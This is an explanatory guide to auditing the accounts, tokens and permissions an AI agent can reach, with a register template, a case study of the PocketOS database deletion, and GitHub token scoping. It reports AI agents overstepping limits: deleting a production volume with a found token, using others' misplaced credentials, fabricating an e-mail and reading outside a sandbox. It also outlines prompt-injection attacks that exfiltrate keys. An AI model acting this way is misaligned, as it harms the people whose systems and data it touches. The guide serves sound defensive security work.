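# Auditing the identities an AI agent inherits: service roles, browser sessions and delegated permissions

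## What an AI agent inherits and what an audit records

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can query a database, change code in a repository or send an e-mail. Almost all of these actions go to services that accept requests only from known accounts, so agents need accounts too. They often use accounts or permissions that people set up earlier for another purpose, such as a developer's login, a server's default role or a permission that a user once granted to an app.

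An identity audit lists every such account an agent can reach, determines what each can read and change, and removes any access the agent does not need. The agent that deleted data at the software company PocketOS, for example, used a forgotten token on a developer's machine.

### The model, its tools and their credentials

An AI agent runs in a loop. A program called the runtime sends the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a structured request, such as a search of the orders table for one customer's name. The runtime executes the request and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who set the task, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the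 request may be separate entities. To the service, the agent is a client application like any other, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online login.

The model has no account of its own. When a tool sends a request, it attaches a credential, and the service responds based on that credential. The actions an agent can take therefore depend on the credentials its tools can use, regardless of the model's instructions.

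In an audit, an *identity* is any account, role, session or grant under which a service accepts a request. A *credential* is the secret or token that proves an identity, such as a password or an access token. NIST, the US standards agency, gives more formal definitions in its *Glossary* (an identity there is a set of attributes that uniquely describes a subject in a given context) and cautions that many of these terms lack a single consistent meaning. The looser usage suits an audit because one person can have several identities at the same service, each with different powers.

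*Authentication* checks that a request comes from the identity it names. *Authorization* determines whether that identity may do what it requests. When an agent tries to delete a database table, the database first checks the password and then checks whether the account has the right to delete tables. Both checks can succeed even if nobody wanted the table deleted. Surapani and colleagues make the same distinction for agents, noting that a valid token does not establish that a person delegated this particular action.

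Most of these credentials are bearer secrets, which work for whoever holds them, from any machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Of these servers, 88% require credentials and 53% rely on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access without sharing a password. These figures may not hold for commercial servers.

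### Kinds of inherited identity

A *service role* is an identity for software rather than a person. Some cloud providers call it a service account. If a nightly backup job uses one to write files to cloud storage, an agent installed later on the same server can write there too.

An *API key* is a string that a program sends with its requests. If a developer pastes the key for a billing service into a settings file, every program that can read the file can use the key.

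A *session cookie* is a value that a browser stores to keep a user logged in. If someone logs in to webmail in the morning, an agent that operates the same browser at noon does not need to enter the password.

A user grants a *delegated permission* to let an application use their access on their behalf. For example, a person might click "Allow" so that a scheduling app can read their calendar. If the app's maker adds an AI agent a year later, the agent may be able to read the calendar under the old permission.

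An agent can also use a *person's login* directly. For example, a programmer logs in to a cloud provider from the command line, and a coding agent in the same terminal then issues commands as that programmer. A drawback, South notes, is that service logs often show no difference between the agent's actions and the person's.

Strictly speaking, an API key and a session cookie are credentials, and the identity is the account behind them. An audit still treats them as separate kinds of identity because an auditor finds and cancels them in different places, and two keys to one account can have different limits.

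### Assigned and reachable credentials

An assigned credential is one that somebody gave the agent for its work. A reachable credential is one that the agent's process could read or use, whether or not anyone meant it to. There are usually more reachable credentials than assigned ones, because an ordinary computer grants access to files by user, not by program. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) observes that a coding agent on a personal laptop has the same access as the laptop's user. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) makes a similar observation about skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Many skills run directly on the user's machine, where they can read configuration files with cloud keys and environment variables, the named values that an operating system passes to each program it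 starts. Security researchers use the term *ambient authority* when a program can use every privilege in its surroundings without a separate grant for each one.

Running an agent in a container, an isolated environment for software, does not protect its keys if they are in the container too. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes such an attack, which requires no software flaw. A coding agent reads a repository whose documentation contains hostile instructions, and it follows them by running a command. The command inherits the keys from the environment, and an outgoing request sends them to the attacker.

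The scenario is constructed, but real malware has collected credentials from developers' machines in bulk. Ganesan recounts that in 2025, malicious versions of the Nx software package took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines and used the AI command-line tools already on those machines to look for secrets.

How much an agent can reach also depends on product settings. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, passes on the user's environment variables except those whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, according to *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026). A DATABASE_URL variable that contains a password would get through this filter. The filter also blocks tokens that some tools legitimately need, and those tools then fail with an obscure login error, which gives developers a reason to switch the filter off. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* documents a stricter setting that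 passes on only the variables the user names. Anthropic warns that any command its own coding agent runs in a cloud session can read the environment's variables, and advises users not to put keys there. An auditor should therefore check what the running process can see under its actual settings rather than rely on a product's general description.

### Why the identities differ between environments

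Software teams usually run the same program in several places. Programmers write and try it in development, often on their own laptops. Staging is a copy for testing before release, and production is the live system with real customers. The code may be identical in all three, but the identity it runs under changes because standard software libraries use whatever credential is available.

Google Cloud's library searches for credentials in a published order. It looks first for a credential file that an environment variable points to, then for a file that a command-line login leaves in the user's home folder, and last for the service account attached to the machine. On a laptop the agent will typically find the developer's login, and on a production server the service account. Staging may have its own service account or share one with production. By default, tokens from the developer's login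 file carry a scope (the label that limits which kinds of action a token allows) covering all of Google Cloud, so only the developer's own permissions limit the agent. An agent can therefore have more power in development than in production, where Google recommends a service account with the fewest possible roles.

The search order matters when somebody leaves a login behind. If a developer once logged in on the production server under the account that runs the agent, Google's library uses that login because it checks for it before the attached service account. Microsoft's library for its Azure cloud tries the machine's managed identity, its equivalent of an attached service account, before the developer's command-line login. That order is safer, but the library can still end up using the developer's login. Microsoft's *Authentication best practices with the Azure Identity library for .NET*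 gives a hypothetical example in which an application runs for months under its managed identity. A developer then logs in on the same machine without telling the support team. An unrelated configuration change later breaks the managed identity, and the library silently switches to the developer's login, which may have more rights or fewer. Microsoft recommends that production code name one specific type of credential instead of searching through a chain.

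Development agents can also hold credentials for production systems. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had switched off the approval step for their agents' commands in development environments that contained credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. The developers had made these temporary tables themselves and meant to rebuild them, and no production data was lost. This is a single anonymised case from a security company, offered as an illustration with no claim about how common such setups are. Still, it shows why an audit cannot rely on the label "development" to determine which systems an agent can access.

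### The identity register

The audit produces a register with one row for each identity in each environment. The table below explains the fields using one invented entry, a key for a billing service. The key was left over from a trial and is on the laptop of a developer who runs an agent that drafts replies to customers.

| Field | What the auditor enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Where the agent runs when it can use the identity | Development, laptop |
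| Identity | The account, role, session or grant, under the service's own name for it | Finance team's billing account |
| Kind | Service role, API key, session cookie, delegated permission or personal login | API key, "trial" |
| Owner | The person who answers for it | Head of finance systems |
| Storage | The place of the credential, with its fingerprint | Settings file in the project folder; 9f3a… |
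| Path | How the agent reaches it | Any command the agent runs can read the file |
| Can read | The data open to it | All customers and invoices |
| Can change | The things it can create, alter or delete | Refunds |
| Can grant | Whether it can create or extend access | No |
| Expiry | The date it stops working by itself | None |
| Last use | The latest use on the service's record | 14 March |
| Revocation | The exact steps to cancel it, and who can take them | Account administrator deletes the key in the billing settings |
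| Decision | Keep, narrow, replace or remove | Remove |

The register must never contain the secrets themselves, because anyone who stole it could then use them. Instead, the auditor records a fingerprint of each key, computed with a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. Under NIST's definition of an approved hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the input or find two inputs with the same string. If keys on two machines have equal fingerprints, they are therefore copies of the same key. Fingerprints protect long random keys well but passwords poorly, since an attacker can hash millions of likely passwords and compare the results. For a password, the register should give only the account and the location.

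The entries for reading and changing should list effective permissions, which are what the identity can do once all policies, scopes and limits apply. The power to grant access has a separate field because access granted by an identity can outlast it. For example, an agent that can create new keys may leave some that still work after the auditor has cancelled the original. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, lists unintended role inheritance as one way agents gain too much access and recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

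Ownership is often the hardest field to fill in. NHIMG, a site on managing software identities, suggests marking anything without a clear owner as unmanaged. The date of last use helps to identify standing access, which stays valid even when no task needs it. But when several programs share a key, its latest use may have nothing to do with the agent.

A key remains valid after the file containing it is deleted. Revoking the key makes it stop working at the service, while rotating it means replacing it with a new one. South adds that when an organisation retires an agent permanently, it should delete the agent's identity as well as its current credentials.

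"Keep" in the last field means that the agent needs the identity as it stands. "Narrow" reduces what the identity can do, and "replace" moves the agent to a different one, such as from a developer's login to a service role. "Remove" ends the access altogether. One candidate for narrowing is the Cloud Security Alliance's example of a token from a two-week pilot that could still read the entire customer table, although the agent needed only a single lookup. Other cases are less clear, because nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to set minimal privileges under that uncertainty, without proposing an answer. Whatever the decision, someone should test the result. In their template for such records, Salomon and colleagues require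 proof of closure, which for a removed key would be a request that the service refuses.

### Searching from the agent and from the services

An auditor can fill the register by searching the machine where the agent runs and the services it uses. On the machine, the auditor works under the agent's user account and lists the environment variables, credential files, command-line logins, browser profiles and connector settings that the agent's process can read, along with any service role the machine supplies. In each provider's administration pages, the auditor lists the tokens, sessions and grants the provider has issued. NHIMG names cloud access systems, automated build machines, secret stores and the app registrations of online services as places to look. Commercial tools have begun to combine the two searches. Okta, which sells identity software, describes one of its products as finding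 agents on employees' machines and listing OAuth grants.

The agent that drafts replies to customers shows why both are necessary. Suppose that it has three identities:

| Identity | Search from the agent | Search from the services |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's login at the code host | Finds the saved login on the laptop | Finds the session in the code host's list |
| Key for the billing service | Finds the key in a settings file | Misses it, as nobody thought to check the billing service |
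| Permission to read the support mailbox | Misses it, as the token is on the servers of the company that makes the mail connector | Finds the connector in the mail provider's list of connected apps |

Even a complete search of the laptop's disk would miss the mailbox permission, because the laptop holds no trace of it. The billing key is easy to find on the laptop, but a search that starts from the services could miss it, because that search covers only the services somebody has listed. If the auditor did check the billing service, its settings page would show a key called "trial" and perhaps the date it was last used, but not that a copy is in a folder the agent can read.

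Fingerprints can match copies of a key across machines, but they often can't match those copies to a service's own list, because many services display a secret only once, when they create it. Auditors usually use the key's public identifier, last few characters or creation date instead. Unmatched tokens that were used recently deserve attention first, because an unidentified program is using them.

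The matching also goes out of date, since one new login on a server can add a reachable credential. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the registry with the live agents and refusing access to any agent or key missing from the registry.

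## PocketOS: a forgotten token on a developer's machine

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database with a token that nobody had given it. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on Railway, a cloud company that hosts applications and their data.

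### The deletion

The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login did not match what a service expected. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for the disk space where a database keeps its files.

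The agent needed a token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses under which customers reach a service. The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the platform. The request contained the token, the command to delete a volume and the volume's identifier, but it did not specify an environment. The volume held production data. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

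When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. The model composed this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The deletion request itself is better evidence, and Railway published the same command.

Crane believed that a token made for domains could change only domains. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the token was an account token, which works in every workspace its owner belongs to. Railway also offers workspace tokens, which work in one workspace, and project tokens, which work in one project or a single environment within it. Outside applications can use OAuth.

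Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful and that customers had been asking for scoped tokens for years. Abdelwahab answers that the right scope existed, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Both have a point, because Railway's narrower tokens limit where a token works, while Crane also wanted to limit what it can do. In the Railway forum thread *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun had already asked for a read-only token and learned that tokens inherit the user's own access. A project token for staging would have prevented the deletion, but the domains were presumably in production, and a project token for production might not have prevented it.

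An audit before the incident could have produced this row in the register:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Environment | Staging task, run from a developer's machine |
| Identity | The founder's Railway account |
| Kind | API key, account-wide, made for custom domains |
| Storage | A file unrelated to the agent's task |
| Path | Any command the agent runs can read the file |
| Can change | Anything the founder can, including production volumes |
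| Decision | Replace with a project token, or remove |

The "Can change" entry has to come from the service, because an auditor who relied on Crane's memory would have written "custom domains".

### The backups and the recovery

News reports differ on the date, the length of the outage and the loss of data. Crane's post settles the date as Friday 24 April, since he describes a Friday afternoon and calls 23 April the day before. The AI Incident Database gives the same date, but *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) puts the deletion on the Saturday.

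The "30 hours" in many headlines is the time between the deletion and Crane's post, not the length of the outage. When he posted, PocketOS was already running again on a three-month-old backup, with large gaps in its data. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at their counters and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment provider was still billing them.

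PocketOS soon recovered the missing three months of data. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces his message with Monday's date, a difference that time zones could explain. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restoration took 30 minutes, but they count from when Cooper contacted Crane, not from the deletion. Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back, so the lasting damage was a weekend of disruption and manual work.

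Crane thought the recent backups had been deleted with the volume, because Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own.

PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The rescue also has limits. A later customer asked for the same help after deleting data inside a database, and the reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the two scenarios were very different, since PocketOS had lost a whole volume. An agent with only a database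 password could cause the later customer's kind of loss.

### What Railway changed

Railway now lets users recover volumes for 48 hours after deleting them through its API, as it already did for deletions on its website. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, gives the incident as the reason. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how it presents the choice of tokens.

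Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own MCP server, which stores no tokens on disk, issues short-lived ones and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach. He writes that its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim does not hold for a case like this one, because the agent called the API directly with a token from a file, and installing the MCP server would not have removed that file.

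"Guardrails", the feature in the title of his post, would not have stopped the deletion either. Railway's *Changelog #0284* (2026) had announced it on 3 April, three weeks earlier. At the time of the incident, the feature's two policies let administrators restrict public web addresses and public network connections.

Account tokens remain as powerful as before. As of December 2026, Railway's *Public API* states that they can perform any action their owner can, and a user creates one by selecting "No workspace". The 48-hour delay makes one harmful action reversible, but a forgotten account token still lets an agent do everything else the token's owner can.

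### Who was at fault

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had written safety rules into its project settings, but neither stopped the request. He faults Railway for not requiring confirmation, for giving the token broad permissions, and for storing backups with the data they protect. He concludes that instructions to a model are only advice and that the API and its tokens must enforce the limits.

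Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had called an old part of the API that lacked the delay. He also said the customer had granted the token to the agent, but his own company wrote in its post that the agent found it on the machine, which means the agent could use the token without anyone having assigned it.

Others hold Crane responsible. genxjamerican (2026) objects in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* that Crane's timeline holds Cursor, Claude and Railway responsible but leaves out Crane himself. On Railway's forum, sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether the company would fix its infrastructure. Someone replied that customers should be fine if they keep production keys out of random files. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

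The criticism of Crane is partly fair, because he created the token and his company had no recent backup that it could restore on its own. But the forum's advice works only if people know which of their keys are production keys, and Crane thought this one was a domain key. Railway concedes that its design made the mistake easy. The forgotten token was one weakness that PocketOS could have removed without waiting for a supplier to change its product.

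### Models that use credentials they find

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour before it released the model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, describes two cases from trial use by Anthropic staff.

In one case, a user asked the model to open a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched an internal system instead of asking the user to log in, found a misplaced personal access token, and used it despite being aware that the token belonged to somebody else.

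In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer where it was running, and used the token to post a question from its user's account to a knowledge-base bot in a public channel. This case is less clear-cut because the user had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer.

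Anthropic also had an older model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal programming work. The check found further occasional cases in which Opus 4.6 aggressively acquired tokens or used overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. Anthropic did not publish a rate, so these examples show that the behaviour happens but not how often.

Anthropic tested this directly in a separate experiment. It took tasks in which a model operates a computer through its graphical interface, made the intended solution impossible, and planted an obviously unwanted shortcut, such as credentials that would get the model past a login page without the user's approval. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to take such shortcuts, but it more often found other workarounds that the user probably did not intend. For instance, when asked to forward an e-mail that did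 not exist, it sometimes wrote and sent one itself. It continued to use workarounds even when its instructions discouraged them.

In Anthropic's programming tests, the model was more consistently cautious than Opus 4.5 about destructive actions. The tests covered more than a hundred realistic scenarios, including some that involved deleting data volumes. About ten weeks after Anthropic reported these results, an agent running the same model deleted the PocketOS volume, which shows that an improvement on average does not rule out a damaging exception.

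Newer models show the behaviour less often, but it has not disappeared. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports rare cases in which the model went beyond its permissions to finish a user's task. Sometimes it overstated what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored internally. At that rate, a company whose agents produce 100,000 responses a day could see up to ten cases daily. In external testing, the model also read files outside the environment it was meant to stay in. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

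For the next version, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios. Anthropic ran the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to confine a program, and most tasks had no solution inside it. The company counted how often each model used credentials or files that lay outside:

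| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The broadly available Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. These percentages are much higher than the 0.01% from internal monitoring because the test was designed to tempt the models, and most ordinary work offers no such opportunity. The newest model's result was low, but it was more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

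Models from more than one developer have behaved this way. In July 2026, OpenAI's evaluation agents used credentials that third parties had left exposed. An auditor should therefore assume that an agent may use any credential it can reach, particularly when its assigned login fails.

### Sweeping a workstation

A sweep lists every reachable credential on a machine. The auditor runs it under the agent's user account because an administrator's account would also reveal files that the agent cannot open, and a colleague's account would miss files that only the agent's user can open. An editor opened from a desktop icon can receive different environment variables from one started on the command line, so the auditor should list the variables in the terminal that the agent uses.

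A person, not the agent, should run the sweep. The output of an agent's commands normally goes to the model and often into a log, so a careless sweep by the agent would spread the secrets it was meant to find. The sweep should also mask values on the auditor's own screen. For each credential, it only needs to print the location, the variable or setting name, the type, the last four characters and a fingerprint. For a password, it should omit the last four characters and the fingerprint.

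| Place | What the auditor looks for | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Keys and passwords that programs receive at start | Passwords inside database addresses |
| Configuration files | Tokens in project, connector and package-manager settings | Files from other or abandoned projects |
| Command-line login caches | Saved logins to clouds and code hosts | A second account saved beside the current one |
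| Keychains | Secrets in the operating system's encrypted store | Tools that hand over a secret on request |
| SSH keys | Private keys for servers and code hosts | Keys already unlocked in memory |
| Repository history | Secrets in earlier versions of files | Old branches and forgotten copies |
| Agent logs | Secrets in recorded commands and their output | Copies that outlast the original file |

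The auditor first prints only the names of the *environment variables*, then inspects suspicious ones with their values masked. These variables are often set in start-up files that the command line reads each time it opens. If the auditor clears a variable but leaves its line in the start-up file, the variable returns in the next session.

A search for *configuration files* should cover the whole home folder and any shared or attached drives. Searching only the current project would probably have missed the PocketOS token, which was in a file unrelated to the task. The search should include connector settings, the files where package managers and container tools save their logins, and `.env` files, which hold a project's settings.

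*Command-line login caches* hold the credentials a tool saves when someone logs in to a service from a terminal. Cloud tools can save several accounts or profiles. The auditor should list all of them, because an agent can often switch profiles by adding one option to a command.

A *keychain* encrypts secrets on disk, but it has to release them to the programs that use them. On a Mac, the system can ask the user before an unfamiliar program reads an entry. This gives little protection if an approved tool passes the secret on. For example, GitHub's command-line tool prints its saved token on request, and Git's credential helpers supply saved passwords to commands run by the same user. The auditor should therefore test whether a tool can obtain a secret without a prompt, and should discard the output.

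*SSH keys* let a user log in to remote machines and code hosts. Each key has a private half, which stays on the user's machine, and a public half, which the user gives to the service. A passphrase can protect the private half on disk, but many developers unlock the key once and leave it with a background program called an SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI. Other programs run by the same user can then log in with the key without reading it. The command `ssh-add -l` lists the unlocked keys by fingerprint without revealing their private halves.

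An SSH key can gain new access without any change on the developer's machine. Railway says that since 1 May 2026 users have been able to upload an ordinary public key to connect to their running services. If a developer uploads the public half of an old key, the private half on the laptop becomes a Railway credential. A search for new files would miss this, so the auditor also has to check the list of keys at each service.

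Repository history keeps earlier versions of every file. If a programmer commits a key by mistake and deletes it in the next version, anyone with a full copy of the repository can still retrieve it. An agent that searches the history to understand a bug may come across the key. Rewriting the history removes the key from one copy but not from copies on other machines, so the owner should revoke it as well.

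*Agent logs* are a newer place where tokens can be exposed. Coding agents commonly save their sessions, including the commands they ran and the output. Crane published the PocketOS command with the token blanked out, but an unmasked log of the original command would contain the token. Deleting the file where the agent found it would then leave a second copy in the log. Command-line history can also hold secrets.

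The auditor should leave each file in place until its owner has identified the credential and revoked or replaced it at the service. If someone deletes the file first, the team may not be able to tell which of several similar tokens to cancel. Afterwards, the auditor starts a fresh agent session and repeats the sweep, because running programs can keep old variables and unlocked keys.

### What secret scanners find and miss

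A home folder usually holds too many files to read by hand, so auditors use secret scanners, which search files and repository history for text that resembles a credential. Gitleaks and TruffleHog are two widely used open-source scanners. Scanners are most reliable with keys in a recognisable format. For instance, GitHub's classic personal access tokens begin with `ghp_`, so a simple pattern finds them with few false alarms.

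For keys without such a marker, a scanner can measure how random a string looks, usually by calculating its Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. The result is in bits per character and is higher when the mix of characters is more even. The password "Rental2026" scores about 3.1. A random string of 32 hexadecimal digits typically scores about 3.7, out of a maximum of 4. A scanner that reports everything above 3.5 will usually catch the random key but miss the password.

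Lowering the threshold would catch more passwords but also flag many harmless strings. Long random identifiers, such as the one for the PocketOS volume, can look just like keys. Scanners therefore also look for nearby words such as "token" or "password". This doesn't help when a developer pastes an unlabeled key into a notes file.

Some scanners also test a key by sending it to the service that issued it, which separates working keys from expired ones and sample text. The test can trigger a security alert and may overwrite the key's last-used date, so the auditor should record that date first. A key that fails the test may still be valid, because the service may accept it only from certain networks or may have been briefly unavailable.

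A file scanner also misses credentials that are not in readable files, such as keychain entries, encrypted browser cookies, keys unlocked in memory and service roles that a cloud machine supplies on request. The auditor has to look for each separately.

Thefts from developers' machines suggest how many credentials those machines hold. By Ganesan's figures, the malicious Nx packages stole a little over two credentials per machine. The machines probably held more, since malware collects only what it has been written to look for.

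A scanner might well have found the PocketOS token and confirmed that it worked, but Crane would not have learned from that result alone that his domain token could delete a production database.

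## GitHub: working out what a token can read and change

The "Can change" entry for the PocketOS token had to come from Railway, not from the token's owner. GitHub, which hosts code repositories, documents its permissions in detail, so it is a good example of how an auditor fills in the "Can read" and "Can change" fields. Coding agents commonly hold GitHub credentials, usually because somebody assigned them, but an agent can also find a misplaced one, as happened in Anthropic's tests.

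### Four credentials a coding agent may hold

A *personal access token* replaces a user's password in commands and programs. The older, classic type has broad scopes, such as `repo`. GitHub (2022) introduced a fine-grained type that lets the user pick individual repositories and separate read and write permissions.

A *GitHub App* is an application with its own identity. An owner installs it on chosen repositories, and it then requests short-lived installation tokens. *GitHub Actions* runs automated jobs, such as tests after each change, that are defined in the repository's workflow files. It creates a token for every job, which an agent running inside the job can use.

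| Credential | Issuer | Repositories | Lifetime | Where to read its permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | A user | All that the user can access | No limit unless the user sets one; GitHub removes tokens unused for a year | Token settings, or a header in GitHub's responses |
| Fine-grained personal access token | A user; an organisation can require approval | Those selected, under one owner, plus read access to all public ones | The user's choice; organisations allow 366 days by default | Token settings |
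| App installation token | GitHub, at the app's request | Those on which an owner installed the app, or fewer | One hour | The app's installation settings |
| Workflow token | GitHub, for each job | The one that contains the workflow | Until the job ends | The workflow file, the repository's default and the job's log |

A classic token made for one project also gives access to every repository its owner joins later. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens instead, but its *Managing your personal access tokens* lists tasks that still need a classic token, such as contributing to a public project when the user is not a member. An auditor may therefore find a classic token that its owner can't yet replace with a fine-grained one.

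An organisation can refuse tokens whose lifetime exceeds its limit. According to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*, refusing a token does not revoke it, so it may still work in the user's own repositories. The register should show a refused token as active until its owner deletes it.

For a GitHub App, the private key it uses to request tokens matters more than the tokens themselves, which expire after an hour. The key doesn't expire, and anyone who holds it can obtain new tokens. If the agent can access the key, the register should have a row for it.

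### From a token to the register

A token can do only what its scopes and its owner's access both allow. For example, a token with the `admin:org` scope gives no administrative power over an organisation if its owner is an ordinary member there. The auditor therefore needs to list both the token's scopes or permissions and the owner's role in each repository.

To find a classic token's scopes, the auditor uses the token to request the headers of a public user profile from GitHub. The response includes a line such as `X-OAuth-Scopes: repo, user`, which lists the current scopes. The request changes no repository. Fine-grained tokens have no scopes to show in this header, so the auditor reads their permissions in the owner's settings. The auditor can then check the repository selection by using the token to read from one private repository inside it and one outside it. The repositories must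 be private for this check because every fine-grained token can read all public ones.

Such a call is more reliable than the token's label because the label is free text. Someone may have named a token "read-only" but ticked `repo`, or changed the scopes later. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* states that scopes cannot restrict an app to reading source code. A classic token that can read private code can therefore also change it, if its owner can.

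GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains what each scope allows, and the auditor can translate the `repo` scope into register entries:

| Field | Entry for a classic token with only the `repo` scope |
|---|---|
| Can read | Code, issues and pull requests in every repository the owner can read |
| Can change | The same wherever the owner can write, plus webhooks, which send data to other services when something happens in a repository |
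| Can grant | Collaborators and team memberships, where the owner can manage them |
| Needs a further scope | Deleting a repository (`delete_repo`); most changes to workflow files (`workflow`) |

The auditor should use this documentation to identify a token's destructive powers, rather than test them. A successful test of `delete_repo` would delete the repository. Inviting a collaborator sends a real invitation, and starting a workflow may publish a release. Testing on a disposable repository avoids the damage but proves little about the production one, where the token's owner may have a different role and the branches may have different protection rules. Refusals are also ambiguous, because a rule on one branch can block a change that the token could make on another. If the documentation leaves it unclear whether the token has a destructive power, it is safer to record that it does.

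### One token, one task

Suppose a coding agent has to summarise the open issues in one private repository. It connects through GitHub's MCP server with a classic token that has the `repo` scope. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) reports that such an agent has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access. The task needs only two tools, one to list issues and one to read them.

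The exact number of tools depends on the server's version. GitHub (2026) lists every tool and its required scope in the README for the June version, and the default set gives this token 39 tools. Of the 16 that can write, seven act on pull requests, six on repositories and files, and three on issues.

The auditor can narrow the token, the tool list or both:

| Set-up | Tools offered | Tools that write | What the token can change |
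|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token with `repo` | 39 | 16 | Code, issues and more, wherever the user can write |
| Same token, server in read-only mode | 23 | 0 | The same as before |
| Fine-grained token that can read issues in one repository | 41 | 16 | Nothing |
| Same token, server limited to the two tools | 2 | 0 | Nothing |

Replacing the broad classic token with the narrow fine-grained one makes the tool list longer. Since January, the server has hidden tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover (GitHub, 2026), which here removes two tools for looking up teams. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool in the set, and GitHub refuses the calls the token doesn't permit. An auditor who counted tools would wrongly conclude that the agent had gained power.

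Read-only mode has the opposite weakness. The tool list looks harmless, but an agent that can read the token from a settings file can send a write request directly to GitHub, just as the PocketOS agent called Railway's API. The token's permissions should therefore be limited first. Shortening the tool list afterwards still helps, because the model has fewer tools to choose from by mistake.

The difference matters most when the agent reads text from strangers. Parkinson and colleagues cite an attack, reported by the security company Invariant Labs in May 2025, in which instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented this. GitHub (2025) has also added a lockdown mode, in which the server withholds public content written by people who cannot push code to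 the repository. For a public project, that would hide many of the issues the agent was supposed to summarise.

A token limited to one task soon becomes too narrow because later tasks need different access. If the next task is to fix a failing build, the agent needs write access to the code, and the task after that may involve another repository. A GitHub App can request a separate token for each task, restricted to named repositories and permissions. An app takes more work to set up than a personal token, which is one reason people still use broad tokens.

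### Code that runs with other secrets

Permission to write code can also give an agent powers that its token does not list. Workflows often use secrets that the repository's owner stores with GitHub, such as a key for publishing a package. An agent that can change what a workflow runs may be able to use those secrets, even though none of them is on its machine.

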